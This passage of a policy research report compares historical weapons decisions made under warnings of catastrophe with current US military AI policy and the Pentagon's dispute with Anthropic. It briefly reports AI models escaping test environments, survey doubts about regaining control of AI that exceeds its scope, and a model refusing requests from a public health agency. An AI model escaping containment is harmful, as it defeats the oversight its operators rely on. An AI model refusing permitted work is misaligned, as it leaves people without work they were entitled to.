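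That figure needs care because people chose from ranges. Of the 56, 45% (about 25 people) chose a higher range for the risk than for the limit, and 16% (nine people) chose the same range for both. Someone in the second group may think the risk is slightly below the limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in their discussion that most respondents believe the risk already exceeds their own threshold, but only the 45% who chose a higher range for the risk clearly believe this. They are still a sizeable group of people who work on national security and consider the danger unacceptable by their own standard.

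### Speed, safety and red lines

The sample as a whole was almost evenly divided on the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development, with 38% wanting a balance, 32% leaning towards safety and 29% towards speed. The three-point difference between the safety and speed groups amounts to three or four people. Only 12% strongly prioritised safety and 2% strongly prioritised speed.

A likely reason is that many respondents think the danger comes from adversaries. Seventy-two percent ranked adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among the top three AI threats to US national security, while 39% ranked people gradually giving up control to AI that high. They most often named slow response to AI-driven threats as a gap in American defences (59%). For someone who worries mainly about an enemy's AI, evidence that AI is dangerous is a reason to build defences faster.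 In written comments, some respondents wanted to focus on outcompeting rivals, while others would have moved resources to arms control even if that meant somewhat less capability.

They agreed far more about specific limits than about speed. The table gives the share who would propose each one as a red line.

| Proposed red line | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Only humans decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
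| AI does not control nuclear command systems autonomously | 89% |
| AI does not start military actions that could cause escalation between states | 70% |
| AI does not conduct autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| AI does not use lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |
| AI does not take part in mass surveillance | 52% |

Support for limits on nuclear weapons was nearly unanimous, as an error could be catastrophic and commanders gain little by removing human control. Support for limits on lethal force was much weaker, as some officers see an advantage in speed. A government could respect the most popular limits and still adopt AI quickly for intelligence, logistics and conventional targeting. Practitioners seem to want this selective restraint. Only 2% thought AI offered the US military no significant opportunities, but just 10% wanted to prioritise AI that was both general-purpose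 and highly autonomous.

Some 61% of respondents also wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Another 10% were opposed, and several of the others would support agreements only if someone could design and enforce them. But respondents rated international coordination the least effective of the listed ways to reduce catastrophic risk. Only 44% had confidence in it, compared with about three-quarters for testing and evaluation. They may think a treaty is worth trying while relying on testing in the meantime, which would be reasonable given how hard it is to verify what a rival's software does.

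### Little confidence that institutions would act

In their written answers, respondents complained that the government had too few technical experts and could not test AI systems independently, which left it dependent on the companies that sell them. They also said there was no agreed process for deciding how to respond to signs of danger. They split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. None of the 42 who answered the specialist questions on cybersecurity was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its intended scope, and almost half said it would depend entirely on how the system was built and deployed.

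A warning is less useful to a government with these weaknesses, because an official who has no laboratory to check whether a model is unsafe must trust either the vendor or the critic. One respondent predicted that safety would "continue to occupy a back seat" to rapid development and deployment. But others blamed slow procurement and fear of failure in the same institutions for holding back military AI, and one described "a culture that confuses caution with control". Distrust of the bureaucracy can therefore support demands for more testing or for fewer obstacles.

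These answers also predate much of the news about AI models escaping their test environments. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, Tkeshelashvili said that the incidents all happened after the survey closed and that she was sure they would have influenced the results. Practitioners in that survey gave high estimates of risk but were evenly split on speed. Repeating it could show whether such incidents raise their estimates, and whether those who raise them also become more willing to slow down.

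In experiments with US officers, Lushenko similarly found that they can support adopting AI systems they do not trust. An officer who expects an opponent to field fast but unreliable software may want some too, so concern about an arms race could keep support for adoption high while trust stays low. Evidence that a system fails might then lead officers to ask for more human supervision without making them less willing to buy the system.

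## Earlier weapons decisions made under warnings of catastrophe

Governments had to respond to warnings of catastrophe long before anyone worried about military AI. Archives and memoirs record what happened after five of these warnings: the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, scientists' advice against the hydrogen bomb, reports of a Soviet lead in missiles, the danger of biological weapons, and the forecast of a nuclear winter.

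### The atomic bomb

In the summer of 1942, a few physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether its heat could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and start a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the atmosphere would not ignite.

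A nuclear explosion could start a spreading fusion reaction in the atmosphere only if fusing nitrogen released energy faster than the hot air lost it as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Hans Bethe, who later ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, quickly calculated that this was extremely unlikely. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure and still found that the energy losses were always larger than the gains. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the three called for more work. Physicists at Oak Ridge made the measurements only in the 1950s, and found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed.

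Compton set a limit on the acceptable risk, according to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who had interviewed him. As quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he would have stopped if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and the calculated figure was slightly lower. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) gives the limit as one in three million, which appears to be a mistake.

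No known calculation produced either number. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the 1946 report contains no probability and no results from which anyone could derive one. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head". Bethe had also told Horgan in 1991 that Compton never saw the calculations. Kent still thinks Compton probably stated the figure, because Compton never corrected Buck.

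If Compton did, the figure records what risk he thought acceptable. A limit of three in a million implies that the end of the world would be about 330,000 times as bad as giving up the bomb. With some 2.3 billion people alive, it amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton was far stricter than many of the practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed about a smaller catastrophe. Kent considers even Compton's limit much too high. He argues that consistency with the rules on radiation hazards would require a risk of no more than about one in a million billion per year.

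The physicists settled the ignition question among themselves. Compton had already approved the first nuclear reactor, under the stands of a Chicago football field, without asking the head of the university. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts his later explanation that the university head could only have said no. The public heard about the ignition question soon after the war. Bethe (1946) was responding to "much public discussion" of it in March of that year, well before Buck's article.

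Emery-Xu and colleagues use the episode as an example of a race overriding safety. In their account, Teller urged the government to delay, and it pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany's bomb project had got. Bethe, however, remembered that Teller was "very quickly convinced" by the calculations. Germany had also surrendered two months before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a more immediate reason for haste was that President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether the bomb worked. The warning led physicists to check the danger and they found no reason to stop, so nobody knows what they would have done if a 1% risk had remained.

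Information about the rival had a greater effect on the bomb programme. Wellerstein (2015) finds in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that American scientists' fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as the United States moved from research to production. That June, Compton wrote that the Germans "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about their work and assumed they knew what the Americans knew. His warning also supported the faster programme he wanted.

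At about the same time, Germany decided not to give the bomb priority. German officials thought it would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. According to the historians Bernstein and Cassidy, German physicists believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima. Germany therefore did not race to build the bomb, unlike the Allies, who feared they were behind. Hitler had also heard that a chain reaction might consume the earth and was "plainly not delighted", as his armaments minister recalled, but Inside Science attributes the German decision mainly to logistics.

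The Allies learned only gradually that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any definite possibility remained that it was wrong. In November 1944, after inspecting captured laboratories and documents, the scientific head of an Allied mission found that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945.

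By the time officials knew they were not in a race with Germany, they had other uses for the bomb, and the project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist at Los Alamos who left because the German threat had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, he writes that some colleagues stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how their work was used. He also recalled hearing Groves remark in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

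Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter in 1939 warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible, later said that he would not have helped had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that he said this in a letter to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died before the first atomic test, and other accounts trace the remark to Newsweek in 1947. Time's *The Year of Dr. Einstein* quotes it as "I would have done nothing for the bomb", while other versions omit "for the bomb". Newsweek's cover called Einstein "The Man Who Started It All", an exaggeration that Isaacson (2008), in *Chain Reaction*, traces to the government's official history. The immediate result of the 1939 letter was a committee that approved $6,000 for experiments. Einstein's remark is good evidence of his own motives, but Groves carried on after receiving reports that Germany was failing.

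### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected. Two months later, Oppenheimer and seven other scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission considered whether the United States should begin a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon that might be a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. All eight opposed it. Six of them wrote that the country should never make such a weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop one.

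Six of the advisers also thought that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that the United States could answer a Soviet attack with its existing atomic arsenal. Fermi and Rabi added that the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge. The advisers warned about what the weapon might do if it worked, so their warning was also evidence of its power.

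The advice went to a small circle of officials, who argued about it mostly in secret. On 31 January 1950, Truman met the three advisers he had asked for a recommendation. By participants' accounts, the meeting lasted only a few minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when they said yes, he said the United States had no choice. He announced the same day that work would go on. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had confessed four days earlier to spying for the Soviet Union, according to the scientific memoir *John Ward* (2020). Most of the pressure on Truman had built up before the confession.

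Truman asked only what the Soviets were able to do, which is enough in a prisoner's dilemma. He would also have needed to ask whether they would hold back if the United States did to find out whether he was in an assurance game. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov did not make Soviet policy and was writing decades later, but he knew that the Soviet work was already under way. His account suggests that a pledge would probably have failed in 1950. It does not show whether the United States could safely have waited until it detected a Soviet test, as Fermi and Rabi had suggested.

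Nobody in the United States or the Soviet Union yet knew how to make a hydrogen bomb. American scientists found a workable design in 1951 and tested it the following year, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955. In 1954, an American test called Bravo produced 15 megatons instead of the expected six, according to a note with the republished text of Bethe's *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). The designers had overlooked how much a common form of lithium would add to the explosion. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The alarm helped bring about the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests, which moved most testing underground but left the weapons in place.

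### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead a very long way, but the launch gave no evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, created the impression that it had many by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of them as early as 1959.

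President Eisenhower had better information than his critics. Photographs from U-2 spy planes showed no large missile deployment, but they covered only part of the Soviet Union, so they could not rule one out. He could not publish them without exposing the flights. He expanded US missile programmes but resisted demands for much larger ones. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960 and, soon after taking office, sped up the Minuteman and Polaris programmes.

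Satellite photographs then allowed a proper count. In September 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the actual numbers at four Soviet missiles and 40 American ones.

The 1961 count of Soviet missiles ended the claim that the United States was behind and strengthened the American position in that year's crisis over Berlin. The American build-up continued anyway, reaching more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965. The programmes already had factories, budgets and supporters in Congress, and officials could now defend them as a way to preserve a lead. The count may still have kept the build-up smaller, because it helped the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, refuse Air Force requests for thousands more missiles.

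In October 1961, the Pentagon publicly announced that the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear strength. The news reassured American officials, but many historians count the exposure of Soviet weakness among Khrushchev's reasons for taking the risk of sending missiles to Cuba the next year.

The United States would probably have raced even if the Soviet Union had proved its boasts, although Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest it might not have. The United States was richer and had just been shocked by Sputnik, a real Soviet success. The Eisenhower administration responded by hurrying its own satellite programme, Vanguard, whose rocket exploded on the launch pad in December 1957. The first American satellite went up in January 1958 on a different rocket, which the Army had been ready to use earlier. Sputnik therefore sped up the American response partly by removing a political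 obstacle to using that rocket.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 after a review by his defence, diplomatic and scientific advisers. Germs are unpredictable in war and may infect the side that uses them. American trials had also suggested that they could kill over very large areas. This evidence of their power favoured restraint, because the United States already had nuclear weapons and a cheap way to kill on that scale would mostly help poorer countries.

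Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for an agreement because doing so was in American interests whatever the Soviet Union did. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention then banned the development and stockpiling of such weapons worldwide, but it had no inspection system.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its programme, partly under cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote after moving to the United States that Soviet officials had not believed Nixon's announcement that the US was ending its offensive programme. Alibek joined the Soviet programme only in 1975, so he was repeating what colleagues had told him, and their disbelief may also have been a convenient excuse. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Soviet biologists, too, cited fear that the United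 States would catch up as a reason to favour performance over safety.

Direct evidence of danger did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme either. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people (Emery-Xu and colleagues misdate the accident to 1982). The work continued for another decade. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the programme's real size only after one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989.

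The United States probably lost little through Nixon's restraint, since it never needed germ weapons to deter a Soviet attack. But his announcement did not reassure the Soviet Union, which had no way to check it. Mutual inspections might have helped both countries by letting the Americans look for the Soviet programme and the Soviets confirm that the American one had ended.

### Nuclear winter

In late 1983, five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published calculations of how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate. They concluded that a nuclear war could darken the sky and freeze much of the land for months, and that using only about 1% of the world's nuclear firepower against cities might be enough. If they were right, a country could ruin itself by attacking even if its enemy never fired back. Soviet scientists obtained similar results. By 1986, other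 researchers using better models predicted a milder "nuclear autumn", still severe enough to ruin harvests.

Unlike the hydrogen bomb advice, this warning reached the public and both governments at the same time. It also came in the autumn of 1983, soon after a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack in September. In November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on alert. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared an attack. President Reagan later wrote that he had been surprised to learn how much Soviet officials feared one, and in January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech.

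In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, and in 1991 they agreed to cut their long-range forces. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader at the time, said in 2000 that research on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. But he had good reason to remember science as his motive, and there are many other explanations for the agreements. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the armed forces, the Chernobyl accident of 1986 had shown how far radiation could spread, and Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years. Mass protests and NATO's new missiles also put pressure on both governments.

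The terms of the agreements suggest that warnings of nuclear winter were not their main cause. The 1987 treaty removed less than a twentieth of the two countries' warheads, and each side still had thousands after the 1991 cuts. Making nuclear winter impossible would have required much deeper cuts. The warnings may have made leaders more willing to negotiate, but other concerns determined what they agreed to.

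Most scientists saw the warning of nuclear winter as an argument for disarmament. The Pentagon, however, told Congress in 1985 that this possibility strengthened the case for deterrence and for Reagan's planned missile defences, because both would make nuclear war less likely.

### When the information arrived and who had it

A warning is easiest to act on before a government has built the factories. Teller asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere before the bomb programme had spent much. By the year Goudsmit's mission established that Germany had no bomb, the Manhattan Project was consuming 0.4% of American GDP. Kennedy, too, had expanded his missile programmes before the 1961 count of Soviet missiles. However, early warnings tend to rest on weaker evidence. In 1942, nobody had measured how nitrogen nuclei fuse, and in 1949 nobody knew whether a hydrogen bomb was possible.

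Secrecy slowed the corrections and made restraint harder. Eisenhower could not show voters the photographs that made him doubt the missile gap, and few people at Los Alamos knew what British intelligence had concluded about Germany. But secrecy can also prevent a race. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that its rivals did not respond because they did not know how far its program had advanced.

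Scientists have also found secrecy hard to organise. Emery-Xu and colleagues take the fission papers that physicists were still publishing around 1940 as a sign that they did not yet feel much pressure to race. But according to an article in Physics Today, one group of physicists foresaw nuclear weapons in the spring of 1939 and tried to restrict what their colleagues published, and self-censorship took more than a year to become fairly complete. Some papers therefore appeared because scientists had not agreed to withhold them, even though several already feared a German bomb.

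The people who judged the information often had a stake in the conclusion. Compton wanted a faster programme when he warned of a German lead, and Groves would have had to justify his project if he had accepted the British assessment. Neither man was necessarily dishonest. Groves held that he must continue while any real doubt remained, and intelligence from outside Germany could not remove that doubt. A government that applies the same standard to a rival's AI programme will never find enough evidence to slow down, because it can never rule out a hidden laboratory.

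Verification helped most when the weapons were large. Satellites could count missile launchers, and the 1987 treaty let inspectors watch missiles being destroyed and visit the bases that had held them. Biological weapons were subject to neither check, and the Soviet Union violated the ban on them for almost two decades.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Governments owned the nuclear programmes and could stop them by order. Private companies develop the most capable AI for civilian customers, so the technology can keep improving even if a defence ministry renounces a military use of it. The companies also learn about new dangers before governments do, whereas Compton worked for the government that would use the bomb.

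A hydrogen bomb has essentially one use, so Truman could have refused it without losing civilian benefits. A general halt to AI would give up far more, including uses in medicine and office software, but governments can ban one use of AI and keep the rest. Biology is a closer comparison than nuclear physics because the same laboratory can produce a vaccine or a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention deals with this by banning hostile purposes, but the Soviet organisation Biopreparat exploited the overlap to hide a weapons programme behind a civilian one.

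Counting AI models is harder still, because a trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, whereas a missile launcher stays where a satellite can photograph it. Inspectors could count data centres or advanced chips to estimate how much computing a country has, but this wouldn't show them how its armed forces use it. A count like that of September 1961 could therefore show that a rival had fewer chips than people feared, and officials might still disagree about its weapons.

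The ignition problem was also unusually easy to settle. Physicists could put an upper limit on the energy that nitrogen would release and show that even this was too little for ignition. Nobody has found a comparable limit on what a future AI system might do. The Bravo test is probably a better guide to AI accidents, since its designers understood most of the physics but missed one important reaction. Present military AI has an advantage over both cases, because its failures can be small and frequent enough for armed forces to learn from them, which is not true of nuclear war.

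These well-known cases are also a poor sample. Historians write about crises and weapons that governments built, and much less about proposals that officials dropped after reading a worrying memo. If warnings often stop proposals this way, these cases understate their effect. All five cases involve the United States, whose archives are more open than most, and four mainly concern nuclear weapons. Oppenheimer, Teller, Fermi and Bethe all took part in the arguments over both the atomic and hydrogen bombs, so those two decisions are hardly independent.

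Survivorship bias distorts the sample in the other direction. If any of these warnings of human extinction had come true, no historians would be left to record it. The archives would therefore contain only extinction warnings that did not come true, whether the dangers had been negligible or the world had been lucky. People who study the fear that the atmosphere would ignite already know that it did not, and the story is now often told as a joke about Fermi taking bets before the test.

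## United States decisions on military AI since 2023

In January 2023 the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The policy allows these weapons but requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must try the weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review most new kinds before development and again before fielding. A month later the State Department launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. States that endorse it make a legally non-binding promise to test military AI systems and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

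In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and vessels within 18 to 24 months. She said it was needed to counter China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people, and promised to keep to the department's rules on responsible AI. The Pentagon therefore decided how many weapons it wanted, and how soon, in response to information about a rival, and used evidence of danger to decide how to test them.

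Faster adoption of AI was already official policy. In November 2023 the Department of Defense published an AI adoption strategy. According to the Department of the Air Force, the strategy aligned earlier guidance so that the entire Defense Department could use advanced tools at scale. In an October 2024 national security memorandum, President Biden likewise directed agencies to adopt the most capable models faster. An accompanying framework forbade them to remove humans from decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

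### The January 2026 memo

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shifted toward faster AI adoption on 9 January 2026. In a six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend. The memo was one of three that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), and Hegseth gave a speech three days later.

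Hegseth implicitly accepted that AI systems might not behave as intended, but ranked that risk below the risk of delay. He estimated neither risk and named no level of misbehaviour that would reverse the ranking. In the simple race game, restraint becomes the better choice once the chance of disaster passes a threshold. Hegseth in effect placed the real danger below that threshold without giving a figure for either, so it is hard for anyone issuing a later warning to show that the danger has crossed it.

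He also applied one ranking to very different uses of AI. The memo's seven priority projects include AI agents for office work and Agent Network, which covers battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). An office agent that misreads its instructions may waste a day's work, but the same fault in a targeting agent could kill people. A commander could reasonably accept imperfect alignment in an office agent and refuse it in a targeting agent.

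In his memo, Hegseth described military AI as a race and assumed that the United States was ahead, but the unclassified text does not mention China or describe any rival's capabilities. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state that knows it has a comfortable lead can be more careful. Hegseth concluded instead that the lead would last only if the department moved faster. That could be right if the lead is small or rivals are catching up quickly, but the memo contains no evidence of either.

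The main orders that bear on caution are these.

| Area | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| Testing and network approvals | Eliminate "blockers" to rapid experimentation and fielding |
| Other internal rules | A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements that Congress has not written into law |
| New models | Deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release |
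| Measures of progress | Report speed of deployment every month, and fund or drop tools mainly according to their use and effect on missions |
| Contracts | Within 180 days, add wording that allows "any lawful use" of AI services |

Hegseth's order is ambiguous about testing. He listed "test and evaluation and certification", along with data sharing, contracting and hiring, as areas where the department must eliminate blockers. An official could read this as an instruction to give testers more staff and equipment so that they finish sooner, or to test less. These readings lead to very different levels of safety, and the officials who must choose between them have been told by their superiors to approach risk "as if we were at war".

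The waiver power could cover most of Directive 3000.09's requirements, because they are department policy rather than statute. The directive already allowed the deputy secretary to waive senior review in urgent cases. Hegseth did not mention the directive, but he told the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

The memo's 30-day target limits how much testing is possible. Developers train a new large language model to replace the old one instead of patching it like ordinary software, so military testers have about a month to evaluate each replacement from scratch. Hegseth made this pace a primary criterion for buying models.

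The memo's measures of progress may matter most in daily work. A project leader who postpones fielding for another round of tests will look slow in the next monthly report, while nobody will record any accident the tests prevented. The unclassified memo doesn't require a matching count of errors, near misses or withdrawn systems. Hegseth did ask for quick feedback from the field, and a force can learn a great deal from small failures if someone records them, but the memo doesn't reward doing so.

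### The dispute with Anthropic

The order on contracts brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic, whose Claude models American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

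In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI made possible activities that existing law was not written to address. The first limit rested on evidence that Claude might be unreliable, while the second rested mainly on concern about how capable it might be.

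US defence secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a supplier wanting a veto over military decisions, but he did not dispute the evidence. When he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not contest. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, if it did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits.

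One of those threats treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential, so they make more sense as ways to settle who decides the limits on its military use. Anthropic wanted a limit on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon could not remove by itself. American law does not prohibit these weapons, so a promise of lawful use leaves the limits on them largely to the Pentagon's own policies, which the Pentagon can change.

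Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. OpenAI, a competitor, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Polborn's model of dangerous competition predicts roughly this outcome. If a buyer can turn to a less restrictive supplier, a cautious supplier loses business without doing much to restrain the buyer.

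Michael wrote the formal justification on 2 March, after the public announcements. He described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warned that Claude might contain hidden biases or drift from its original behaviour, or that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a war. Hegseth had told the department in January to accept alignment and security risks of this kind, but Michael found them unacceptable in Claude because he no longer trusted Anthropic.

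Anthropic cited the unpredictability of AI models as a reason to keep Claude out of lethal decisions, while the Pentagon used it to justify excluding Anthropic from military networks. Anthropic's conclusion also depends on how much harm a mistaken strike would do, and the Pentagon's on whether Anthropic was more likely than other suppliers to interfere. According to the district court, government lawyers later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

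The Pentagon's better argument was that a commander who depends on a supplier's model in an operation needs to know that it will keep working. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed that officers call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank sympathetic to the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty. That uncertainty would be a reasonable ground for choosing another supplier even if every limit Anthropic wanted were wise.

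Anthropic replied that it could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Amodei had confirmed before the designation that the company did not object to the use its executive had questioned. He had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That help would remove much of the reason to worry about depending on Anthropic, though changing suppliers in wartime would still be disruptive.

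### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend a separate designation under a 2018 law on supply chain security. Its judges weighed one company's financial loss against judicial control over how the Pentagon buys "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

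The designation under the 2018 law remained in force, which left a legal basis for removing Claude. An internal memo in early March had given commanders 180 days to do so, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Breaking Defense (2026), which obtained the notice, reported that this was almost a month before the department-wide deadline.

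On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had not shown that Anthropic might sabotage its own model. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulation. The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested.

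The two accounts of those refusals conflict less than they appear to. Lin described a 2025 case in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which has more safeguards than the version for national security users. Anthropic then worked to resolve the problem. The case gives a court little evidence of sabotage, but some support for the view that an official is entitled to worry about refusals.

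At the May hearing, two of the appeal judges had treated the technology's unpredictability as supporting the Pentagon's case. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas saying the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". In his majority opinion, Katsas left it to the president and the secretary of war to balance such risks. Neither he nor Lin decided whether Claude was safe enough for lethal autonomous warfare, the subject of Anthropic's original warning.

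On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### Demand for a dangerous model

On 27 February, Trump wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it". On 17 April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. According to news reports that month, which the district court cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to deploy it.

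The NSA collects foreign communications and attacks foreign networks. It is part of the Department of War, which had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Accounts of that report differ on what they were doing. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) says in its headline that the model was already in use for attacks. *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях* (Сизов, 2026), a summary in Ukrainian, says the engineers were helping the agency apply Mythos and that it was unclear whether they or the model had taken part in hacking operations. Either way, the agency probably would not have let the engineers in if it had seriously feared sabotage by Anthropic.

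Civilian agencies also wanted the model. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 10 June that agencies were pressing for new AI tools, but the White House had not said whether they could use Anthropic's. Two weeks later, parts of the NSA lost access to a version called Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). At the time, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand was warning that the most advanced AI could speed up both cyberattacks and cyber defence.

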